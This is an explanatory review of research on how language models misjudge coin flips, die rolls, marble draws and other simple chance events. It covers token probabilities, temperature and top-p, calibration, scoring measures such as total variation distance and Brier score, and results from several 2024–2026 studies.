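# How language models misjudge coin flips, die rolls and other simple chance events

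## The ways a language model gives a probability, and how they are scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write by adding one small piece of text after another. A random draw usually picks each piece, so chance affects nearly everything they write, but that does not make them good at handling chance. A model asked for the odds on a fair coin will normally give the right answer, one half, but when asked to flip the coin it may answer "heads" almost every time. This difference matters when people use a model in place of a random sample, for example to simulate survey respondents, generate artificial data or choose actions according to a set policy (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026, *Sample What You Say*).

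Researchers often report "the probability" a model gives to heads, but they do not all mean the same number. Following a single answer from the prompt onwards helps show why.

### From a prompt to one token

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. When a prompt arrives (the text that a user or a program sends), the model computes a raw score for every token in that vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. They can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

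pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually change. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities and one above 1 flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four candidate tokens and logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate has a probability of 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.637 at 1 and 0.453 at 2, and remains the most likely token at all three temperatures.

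For a coin, only two tokens matter, and the formula becomes simpler. The odds of heads against tails are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the logit of heads minus the logit of tails. If a model gives "heads" 0.999 and "tails" 0.001 at a temperature of 1, the gap is about 6.9. At a temperature of 2, heads still gets 0.969. Even at a temperature of 10, heads would get two-thirds. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives 2 as the maximum temperature for the OpenAI model it tested.

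These steps give a probability distribution over tokens, and a decoding method then picks one token from it. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) treats reshaping the distribution and drawing from it as separate operations, and criticizes most accounts for leaving out the draw. The draw picks a random point on a line of length 1, where each token occupies a stretch as long as its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a model that leans even slightly towards heads answers heads every time. In *Heads or Tails* (2025), a model with such a lean missed the fair coin by 0.500 under greedy decoding, on a mismatch score where 0.5 is the worst possible result for a fair coin. With a random draw from the two most probable tokens, the same model came within about 0.01 of the fair coin.

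Milder settings can have the same effect. Many services discard improbable tokens before the draw, often by a rule called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) ran the Qwen3 models at the recommended settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. At these settings, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 and tails 0.1 would always answer heads. The temperature raises the probability of heads to about 0.975, which exceeds the 0.95 threshold alone, so top-p discards tails.

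The logits come from training. A base model learns only to continue text, by adjusting its internal parameters to make the text in its training collection as probable as possible. Nothing in this objective refers to real coins. As Aboulalaâ puts it, a high probability means that a piece of text is typical, not that it is correct. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or rewards. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the post-trained version was a worse sampler than the base model.

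### Four readings of one fair coin

When a model is asked to flip a fair coin and answer in one word, the quickest way to get its probability of "heads" is to read the token probability, which the softmax gives before any token is drawn. Some companies' interfaces return the logarithm of this probability along with the answer. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) used this feature of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's services in *Certain but not Probable?*. Both services returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so the researchers put the remaining probability into one category. They also told the models to respond only with the result, because any words before the answer change its probability.

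"Heads" with a capital, without one, or with a space in front can also be different tokens, so Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, add the probabilities of such variants together. Arabi and colleagues give the general rule that the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that state it. For one-word answers, the method takes little compute and has no sampling noise. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, uses it.

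Measuring answer frequency takes more work, because the tester must send the prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation so that no earlier flip is visible, and count the heads. Jang and colleagues used 200 calls per test, and Gu and colleagues used 1,024. If the answer is a single token, the temperature is 1 and no sampling rule removes unlikely tokens, the frequency will approach the token probability as the number of calls grows.

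Token probability and answer frequency can differ when a model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called a trace, before its answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this practice to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good final answers. The model may settle on a side in the trace, before it gives the answer. If half of the traces arrive at heads and half at tails, a tester who reads the token probability after each trace will find it close to 1 for one side or the other, even though the answer frequency is 50%. For this reason, Gu and colleagues counted sampled answers in their main experiments and switched reasoning off when they wanted token probabilities.

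The stated probability is the model's reply to a different prompt, such as "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?" The model generates the reply, "50%", token by token like any other text, rather than reading it off the probabilities it would put on "heads" and "tails" when asked for a flip. The reply can be right while those probabilities are badly wrong, as *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports for coins and dice. *SelfReflect* (2025) tested something closer to a readout by having models summarise the spread of answers they would give over many samples. Prompting, reasoning and further training all failed to produce a faithful summary.

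A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that a particular answer is right. For example, a tester might flip a coin out of the model's sight, have the model guess the result, and then ask how likely the guess is to be right. If the coin is fair, the model should say 50% whichever side it guessed. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the model guessed tails, it should say 30%.

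### Calculating, predicting, simulating

Whether a model is wrong to assign "heads" a probability of 0.999 depends on what the user wanted. Three requests about a coin look similar but call for different behaviour.

A request to calculate the odds has one right answer. When asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, a model should put nearly all of its token probability on "one half", and a model whose answer changed from call to call would be doing badly.

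A request to predict the outcome ("I have flipped a fair coin; which side is up?") also has one right answer, but no forecaster can know it. Every guessing strategy is right half the time on average, so a model that always guesses heads does as well as any other. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is the best strategy. It is right 70% of the time, while a model that guesses heads at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

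A model asked to simulate an event ("flip a fair coin") should answer heads on half of the calls. No single reply can be wrong, so Arabi and colleagues point out that what matters is how often each outcome appears. Collapse, the concentration of nearly all answers on one outcome, is therefore a failure in a simulation, but a model asked to predict the flip can name the more likely side every time and still do as well as possible.

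Published tests do not always distinguish simulation from prediction. Lovering and colleagues give models a sentence to finish, for instance about a man who reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and grabs one of a certain colour. They hold that the next-word probabilities should be proportional to the counts. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the proportional figure is 50.2%. This is a bad simulation of the bag, though as a prediction it favours the more likely colour, with far too much confidence. The researchers present their standard as a norm, and they grant that missing it may not hurt one user in one exchange, since either colour is a possible result. They worry about the effect of repetition. For example, a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones does harm that can't be seen in any single conversation.

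### Why coins and dice

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the event itself, and the forecaster can't get any information that would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's remark that not knowing the chances of events is quite different from knowing the events to be equally likely. Either state may justify a forecast of 50% for a coin, but the forecaster would learn a lot about the coin's odds from a hundred flips if its bias were unknown, and nothing if the coin were already known to be fair.

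Whether uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) depends on how one describes the event. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, observe that someone with the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict it better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. This hardly matters for a language model prompted with a sentence about a fair coin, because there is no physical coin to learn about, only the known odds. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, states that if a forecaster knows the long-run frequency of an outcome and nothing else that bears on the next trial, the rational degree of belief in that outcome equals the frequency.

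With a coin or a die, the tester knows the right distribution exactly, 1/2 for each side or 1/6 for each face, and can attribute any departure from it to the model. The cause is harder to identify in more complex tests. Jang and colleagues also compare a model with American opinion surveys, where a mismatch could come from poor knowledge of Americans as well as from poor sampling. The right odds are also less clear in some games that seem simple. Toney-Wails and Wails include a dart throw at a map and score it against equal odds for every country, about 0.4% each, although a real dart would hit Russia far more often than Malta.

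### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Calibration to known odds means that a model's probabilities match the odds of the outcomes. Lovering and colleagues test this with marbles. Calibration of confidence means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The confidence may be a number the model states or the token probability of its answer.

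A model can state well-calibrated confidence without giving answers in the right proportions, and vice versa. If it answers "heads" every time it predicts a fair coin flip and states 50% confidence, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't match the coin's even split. Another model might divide its answers evenly between heads and tails but state 95% confidence each time, which is far too high because it will be right only about half the time.

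Engineers often treat a high token probability as a sign that an answer is sound. A probability of 0.999 for "heads" can therefore also be read as a sign that "heads" is a valid reply to a request for a coin flip, as "seven" would not be. Toney-Wails and Wails score validity and agreement with the odds separately. Every reply in their ten scenarios was valid, but the probabilities and entropies did not consistently match the theoretical values.

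### Three scores

Total variation distance measures how far a model's distribution p lies from the known odds q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap at all. When testers count answers, chance alone produces some distance. A perfect simulator of a fair coin would show an average distance of about 0.03 over 200 flips and about 0.19 over five. Arabi and colleagues subtract the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. Lovering and colleagues use another measure, the Wasserstein distance, which has a different scale. In one of their examples, the right split is 0.34 to 0.66. A model that puts all the probability on the less likely option scores 0.93 by their measure and 0.66 by total variation.

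Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits:

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a fair die has 2.58 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome is more likely, so a 70:30 coin and a 30:70 coin have the same entropy. It can also understate uncertainty when it is calculated from a model's own token probabilities, as Grünefeld and colleagues do to estimate one form of aleatoric uncertainty. If a model put nearly all its probability on one side of a fair coin, that estimate would be close to zero, even though the flip is as uncertain as a two-way event can be.

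The Brier score grades forecasts against what happened:

B = (1/N) Σₙ (fₙ − oₙ)²

The Brier score is the average of (fₙ − oₙ)² over all flips, where fₙ is the forecast probability of heads on flip n, and oₙ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Lower is better. Some versions add the squared errors for both sides of the coin, which doubles every score. The Brier score is a proper score, which in Gruber's definition means that predicting the true distribution minimises it. If heads has a known probability q, a constant forecast f has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The first term comes from the randomness of the flip, and no forecast can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for departing from q, and it is zero when f = q.

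Toney-Wails and Wails measured a probability of 0.999 on "heads" for GPT-4.1 with an explicitly fair coin. The total variation distance from a fair coin is ½(0.499 + 0.499) = 0.499, and the entropy is 0.999 × 0.0014 + 0.001 × 9.97, or about 0.011 bits. As a forecast, 0.999 has a penalty of almost 0 when the coin lands heads and 0.998 when it lands tails, so the expected Brier score is about 0.499, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who answers 50% every time.

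| Probability on heads | Distance from a fair coin | Entropy (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.881 | 0.29 |
| 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.011 | 0.499 |

The two 0.499s in the bottom row are close to a coincidence, since the Brier score is 0.25 plus the square of the total variation distance. The middle row matters more for interpreting test results. A 70:30 lean would be obvious to anyone who counted a few hundred flips, and it shows clearly in the total variation distance, but it raises the Brier score by only 0.04 and lowers the entropy by about an eighth of a bit.

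## Token probabilities for a single flip, roll or draw

The 0.999 probability for "heads" comes from a small study of ten everyday chance events, which Toney-Wails and Wails published in November 2025 for a workshop on uncertainty in language processing. Their test of a single flip is about as direct as possible, because the answer is one word and they read its probability from the model's output.

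### Ten everyday chance events

Toney-Wails and Wails tested the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which they identify as DeepSeek-R1-0528. Half of their prompts describe an action, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die or spinning an American roulette wheel, and half ask the model to choose an item from a set, such as a playing card, a book of the Bible or a Shakespeare play. Each prompt had a plain version ("Flip a coin") and a version with a cue about the odds, such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The researchers sent each version to each model five times, for a total of 200 answers, and averaged the token probabilities of the answers.

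| Event | Known odds of each outcome | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, with cue | DeepSeek, plain prompt | DeepSeek, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.978 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Roulette | 0.0263 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.0256 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |
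| Playing card | 0.0192 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Book of the Bible | 0.0152 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bingo ball | 0.0133 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.872 | 0.7 |
| Dart at a map | 0.004 | 0.227 | 0.19 | 0.783 | 0.6 |
| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.36 | 0.028 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every answer was valid, counting DeepSeek's bingo and roulette answers, which gave the number without the letter or colour. But the models always gave their answer a higher probability than the known odds. For an explicitly fair coin, GPT-4.1 would produce tails about once in a thousand calls. The word "fair" raised the entropy from 0.0002 to 0.0083 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. On the fair die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.924. Its total variation distance from a fair die was 0.757, while a die that always landed on the same face would score 0.833.

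GPT-4.1 spread its probability much more widely over Shakespeare's plays and over the calendar when the prompt asked for a uniform choice. DeepSeek did the same with the plays. But asking DeepSeek for a random card raised the mean probability of its answer from 0.6 to 0.994, and it named the seven of hearts in all five calls.

Toney-Wails and Wails rank the coin and the die as GPT-4.1's worst results and the bingo ball and the date among its best, based on the difference between the model's probability and the known odds. The ranking depends heavily on that measure. With 75 bingo balls, the correct probability is so small that a model can be wrong by a large factor and still differ from it only slightly. By ratio, the coin is one of GPT-4.1's better results. Its 0.999 for heads is twice the correct probability, while its 0.04 for a bingo ball is three times too high and its 0.028 for a date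 is ten times too high.

### How far five samples and twenty tokens go

In principle, one call is enough to read a token probability, and repeating the call mainly checks whether the service returns a similar number each time. Five calls would be far too few to measure how often a model says "heads" by counting its answers, so the small sample matters more for the study's list of favourite answers. Across both versions of the prompt, each model answered "heads" in all ten coin-flip calls and "4" in all ten die-roll calls. A fair coin would land heads ten times running about once in a thousand tries, and a fair die would show ten fours about once in 60 million, so these favourites are real. The evidence for a favourite roulette pocket is weaker. GPT-4.1 named 27 black in two of five calls, but a fair wheel would repeat some pocket within five spins about a quarter of the time.

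The 20-token limit also distorts the entropy calculation, which lumps all other tokens into one extra category. The researchers say this probably underestimates the entropy slightly. The effect is negligible for a coin or a die but can be large for events with many more outcomes. Suppose a model simulated bingo perfectly and gave each of the 75 numbers, as single tokens, a probability of 1/75. The 20 visible tokens would hold 27% of the probability and the extra category 73%, so the calculation would give about 2 bits instead of 6.23, and the model would look badly miscalibrated. Seven of the ten events have more than 20 possible outcomes, so their entropy figures are weak evidence. The limit doesn't affect the probabilities in the table, because the service reports the answer's own probability directly.

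DeepSeek's figures for the die are harder to interpret. It answered "4" every time, although the mean probability of that answer was 0.3 with the plain prompt and 0.593 with the fair die. Sampling from those probabilities would have produced ten fours with a chance of at most about one in 5,600. Always choosing the most probable token wouldn't explain the result either. The entropy with the plain prompt was 1.24 bits, which means some token had a probability of at least 0.42. The mean for "4" was only 0.3, so it can't have been the most probable token in every call. Toney-Wails and Wails don't explain the mismatch. Their GPT-4.1 figures have no such inconsistency, so they are safer to rely on.

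### Marbles, trees and intervals

A test of two models on ten prompts can show that collapse happens, but not how it varies with the odds. Lovering and colleagues published a much larger test at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. It covers twelve models, eight with downloadable weights (from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Gemma families) and four from OpenAI. The models were already a little old by then, and the newest from OpenAI was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

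Lovering and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with numbers and words, which gave three datasets:

- The colours dataset has 165,000 problems about random draws, mostly of marbles or shirts, with two colours in stated numbers. The numbers run from 1 to 999.
- The word problems, 33,600 of them, leave more to inference. In one, lightning strikes a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, all about the same height, and the model has to name the species of the tree it hit.
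- The intervals dataset has 4,500 problems in which someone samples a whole number uniformly from a short range, such as 2 up to but not including 5. Each valid number should then get the same probability.

The researchers calculated three quantities for each problem. Probability mass is the total probability on the valid options. If a model puts only 0.3 on "red" and "blue" together, the split between them means little. Relative entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the correct ones, so a negative value means the model has concentrated its probability too much. Wasserstein distance is their measure of calibration to known odds. In their two-option examples, it equals the straight-line distance between the model's pair of probabilities and the correct pair, which is √2 (about 1.41) times the total variation distance when all the probability is on the valid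 options.

A score doesn't show what pattern a model's answers follow, so Lovering and colleagues also compared the answers with a few reference behaviours. A model may be calibrated, or it may put all its probability on the option with the higher number, the one with the lower number, the one the prompt mentions first or the one it mentions second. Another category, "null", is for models that put most of their probability on words that aren't options.

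For a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%. This is equivalent to odds of about 332 to 1, when the correct odds are about 1.01 to 1. In a thousand fresh requests, the model would draw about three blue marbles instead of 497. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.494, and the entropy is about 0.03 bits instead of 1. Red has the higher number and also comes second in the sentence, so this answer fits two of the reference behaviours equally well. Telling them apart requires many problems, so the researchers grouped problems into balanced sets of 100, in which the first number was higher half of the time.

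Over the whole colours dataset, the OpenAI models mostly picked the higher number, while some of the others leaned towards the first or second option. (Word order and the frequency of numbers in training text both affect the results, and a later section covers them.) Confidence didn't follow the odds sensibly. GPT-4o was far more certain about a near tie than it was in another of the study's examples, with 51 purple items and 98 white ones, where it gave white a probability of 0.755, not far from the correct 0.658.

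| | Colours | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the higher number | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Everything on the higher number | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Everything on the first or second option | 0.71 | 0.71 |

These are average Wasserstein distances for some of the post-trained models and some simple rules, and lower is better. GPT-4o's 0.40 on colours corresponds to an average total variation distance of about 0.28. Giving the option with the higher number 70% in every problem, whatever the actual counts, did better than all twelve models on both datasets, and so did choosing probabilities at random. Six models did better on colours than a rule that gives the option with the higher number 100%, but none did on the word problems. The word-problem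 scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI's models put a good deal of probability on words that weren't options, which raises the distance however well a model divides the rest.

Most of the error came from concentrating probability on too few outcomes. On colours, the base models had a relative entropy slightly above zero, so they split probability between the two colours about as evenly as they should have, or slightly more evenly. But they put only 0.30 to 0.54 of their probability on the valid colours, which makes that split hard to interpret. The intervals give a cleaner comparison because the base models put at least 0.82 on valid numbers. Their average distance from the right probabilities was 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 for the post-trained versions of the same models. The post-trained versions gave their most probable number 66% of the probability on average, when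 23% would have been right.

The models' poor scores seem to have had little to do with the wording of the templates. The researchers had GPT-4o write 500 introductions to put in front of the colour problems, and then 500 new templates, and reran three of the models on both sets. The introductions barely changed the scores, and the new templates left them about the same or somewhat worse. The models did sometimes produce proportionate probabilities on individual problems, with a distance below 0.05.

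*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, where Lovering works, reran the marble test on newer models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with 10,000 examples for each. None came closer to the right probabilities than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 always picked the colour with the higher number. GPT-4.1-mini almost always picked whichever colour came first, regardless of the numbers. According to the paper, most of OpenAI's reasoning models don't return token probabilities, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them only with reasoning switched off, so the results apply only to answers given without reasoning.

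### Should a token probability match the odds?

Both studies hold that a model's token probabilities should match the known odds. Toney-Wails and Wails consider a model's behaviour in a chance scenario trustworthy only when its probabilities match the intended distribution. Wagner and Abend (2025) reject that view in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They argue that comparing token probabilities with known odds often confuses two different tasks.

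One of these tasks is distribution estimation, in which a model learns to reproduce the frequencies in some body of data. Pretraining is an example. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and the model minimises its average penalty by matching the frequencies. Suppose a model reads only truthful reports of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If it gives heads a probability of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.88 bits per flip. If it gives heads 0.999, the average rises to 2.99 bits, because the penalty is large whenever the coin lands tails.

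The other task is response prediction, in which the model returns a single answer and gets credit if the answer is right. The arithmetic is now quite different. If the model guesses heads with probability g, its expected accuracy on the same coin is

0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g

For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, accuracy rises linearly with g, the probability of guessing heads. Accuracy is therefore highest at g = 1, where always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for guessing in proportion to the odds. Wagner and Abend note that humans tend to add randomness to their guesses even when it makes them less accurate.

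For a simulation, the total variation distance from the coin is |g − 0.7|. This is zero for proportional guessing (g = 0.7) and 0.3 for a model that always answers heads (g = 1), so no single value of g is best for both prediction and simulation.

Wagner and Abend think post-training moves models from the first task towards the second, because it rewards individual answers and the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best one. In practice, developers limit this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Wagner and Abend also think critics make a category error when they call a post-trained model overconfident because its token probabilities exceed its accuracy. In their view, nobody should have expected the two to match.

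Their objection goes beyond post-training. Even a perfect model of text would not be a perfect model of the world, because people don't mention things in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. In the same way, a base model's leaning towards "heads" may reflect how people write about coins. They recommend asking the model to state the odds, which they call second-order prediction. The conference abstract, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, describes this as the only theoretically sound method. In the full paper, they also allow for a separately trained probability estimator. They acknowledge that the probabilities models state are often poor, but consider this a shortcoming that further training could fix.

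### What the prediction argument excuses

Wagner and Abend don't discuss either study, so their argument has to be applied to each test separately. It fits best where a model picks the likelier outcome and someone reads the token probability as the odds. GPT-5.2 behaves on the marble test as a predictor should, even when the margin is one marble in 197.

The argument is weaker than it looks for a fair coin, because every way of guessing is equally accurate when the odds are even. Aiming for accuracy therefore can't explain why the models settled on heads, or why they settled on "4" for the fair die.

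"Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die" are requests to carry out a chance event. GPT-4.1's answers fail as simulations, and the prediction argument doesn't apply because there is no hidden result to guess. For a similar request, to "choose a random number", Wagner and Abend suggest that the model report the whole distribution instead of relying on its outputs to have the right frequencies. This is reasonable advice for a programmer who can add a random number generator, but it is less useful to someone who wanted one coin flip, because somebody still has to make the draw.

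Another weakness is that some of the other prompts don't mention chance. If the prompt is only "Pick a Shakespeare play", a person who always answered "Hamlet" would be doing nothing wrong, and it isn't clear why each play should have a probability of 1/39. Among the prompts that ask for a choice from a set, only those that call for a random pick have known odds in the strict sense.

Before each marble problem, Lovering and colleagues told the post-trained models, in varying words, to be calibrated. One version reads "Produce tokens with probability calibrated to the numbers in context." A model that followed this instruction would not name the more common colour every time. The problems therefore can't be read as invitations to guess, even though each sentence breaks off before the colour. Models may not be able to adjust their own token probabilities on request, but that would not support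 the prediction argument, which is about a model's goals rather than its abilities.

The templates also pose a problem for the argument. In one, Jane picks a marble at random "and saw it was the color", and the model has to supply the next word. Wagner and Abend distinguish outcomes a speaker has observed from outcomes she must guess, and they accept that if the speaker always reports truthfully what she saw, the word probabilities should equal the event probabilities. Jane has seen the marble, so by their analysis the probabilities for the next word should be close to those Lovering and colleagues require, unless there is reason to think people report red marbles more readily than blue ones.

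Jang and colleagues explicitly asked for samples, so the argument doesn't apply to their results either. A 70/30 split requires a gap of about 0.85 between the two logits, but the gaps they measured in GPT-4o ranged from 3.75 to more than 16.

Some results would be wrong whatever the goal. A good predictor would always give the highest probability to the most likely outcome, or to one of several equally likely ones. But in the example with 51 purple items and 98 white ones, GPT-4o-mini gave purple a probability of 0.998. Arabi and colleagues found a more extreme case with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gave heads a probability of 0.678 for a coin described as landing heads once in 200 flips. The table below treats the token probabilities first as a way of guessing and then as a simulation. For the Qwen model, it assumes that the rest of the probability was on tails.

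| Model and event | Accuracy as guesses | Best possible accuracy | Distance from the known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fair coin, "heads" 0.999 | 50% | 50% | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1, fair die, "4" 0.924 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, 98 blue and 99 red, "red" 0.997 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 0.494 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 51 purple and 98 white, "purple" 0.998 | 34.3% | 65.8% | 0.656 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, coin with 0.5% heads, "heads" 0.678 | 32.4% | 99.5% | 0.673 |

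The top three rows are perfect as predictions but bad as simulations, and the bottom two are bad as both. A distance score alone can't separate the two groups, because GPT-4.1's die probabilities are further from the known odds than those of either model that favoured the wrong side. Lovering and colleagues' reference behaviours help to tell such failures apart. A model that always picks the higher number may be doing the wrong task well, but one that always picks the first option isn't using the numbers at all.

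Qwen's probabilities are also off for other distributions. Arabi and colleagues calculated the model's exact probability for every outcome of 27 distributions, each with at most 12 possible outcomes, without sampling any answers. The median total variation distance between the model's distribution and the stated one was 0.37.

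## Answers over many separate requests

Counting answers over many separate requests works for any model, including those whose makers don't share token probabilities. The tester then has to check whether the counts are plausible given the known odds.

### From counts to a verdict

Suppose a model answers "heads" on 170 of 200 requests to flip a fair coin. A fair coin averages 100 heads in 200 flips, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. The model's count is 70 above that average, or 70/7.07 = 9.9 standard deviations. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven in about six of every 10²⁵ sets of 200 flips. Statisticians call that chance the p-value, and by convention they reject the hypothesis of a fair coin when the p-value is below 0.05. The same count gives an estimate of roughly 80% to 90% for the model's long-run share of heads.

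For a die or a set of digits, testers use the chi-square statistic, which compares the observed count Oₖ of each outcome with the expected count Eₖ:

χ² = Σₖ (Oₖ − Eₖ)² / Eₖ

For the coin this gives 70²/100 + 70²/100 = 98, which is about 9.9 squared. Decimal numbers have too many possible values to count one by one, so testers use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the share of answers at or below some value and the share expected to be.

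A tiny p-value rules out chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias, because it also depends on the number of flips. With 1,024 flips, a 53.1% share of heads is enough to reject a fair coin. With 50 flips it takes 66%, so the test would usually miss a model's 60:40 lean.

### Digits, decimals and bell curves

Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked models to sample one value from a uniform distribution on a set, such as the digits 0 to 9, a few colours, or the word "yes" in different languages. Other prompts asked for a decimal number between 0 and 1, or for a draw from a Gaussian (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The models reasoned before they answered. These are the p-values for three of the targets:

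| Target | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 1 × 10⁻²³⁵ | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| Decimals from 0 to 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰³ |
| Gaussian | 1 × 10⁻¹²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁴² |

A sampler that drew evenly from only five of the ten digits would have a p-value of about 10⁻²¹⁴ after 1,024 draws, and all four models were more uneven than that. The mildest failure in the table, Gemini 3.0 Pro on the Gaussian, has a D of roughly 0.2, which means that the share of answers below some value is off by about 20 percentage points.

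The favourites were often 7, 42 or a number near the middle of the range. OLMo-3, a third model family, had similar problems. But the bias wasn't always towards a particular value. When the options were listed as left, right, up, down and fire, the model preferred "up", the third option. When the list began with up and down, it preferred "left", which was now third, and "right".

Gu and colleagues then varied the sampling settings one at a time. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and a wide range of top-p values, along with top-k, a similar rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most probable tokens. For uniform distributions, the p-value stayed near zero at every setting. For Gaussian distributions, the highest p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at a temperature of 1.8. The models still failed the test at temperatures up to 10, and at such high settings they often failed to put the number in the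 required box or gave absurdly large numbers. Temperature affects every token in the reply, so a setting high enough to even out the digits also makes stray tokens likely elsewhere.

Reasoning wasn't the cause either. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it had to choose a number from 1 to 100. With reasoning on, the models' only source of chance was still the ordinary sampling of tokens, even if the trace mentioned another. In a summary of one Gemini 2.5 Pro trace, the model tries 7, then reports that its random number generator has produced a 3, but it had no generator to call, and its final answer was 8.

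### A patrol that an attacker can predict

Uneven choices matter more when somebody can exploit them. Gu and colleagues imagine a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request. An attacker who has watched the agent for a while then attacks one server, and succeeds unless the agent inspects it. The attacker's best target is whichever server the agent inspects least, so the chance of success is

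1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

where each p is the probability of inspecting that server. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1/4. No patrol can hold the attacker below 75%, and only an even one gets there.

The prompt told the models to use this strategy, selecting each server with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit them. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini-3 Flash still allowed the attacker a success rate of 96.6%, and Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash allowed 99.9%. Chance accounts for very little of this. A perfectly even sampler would allow about 77% over the same number of calls, because one server is always selected slightly less often than the others.

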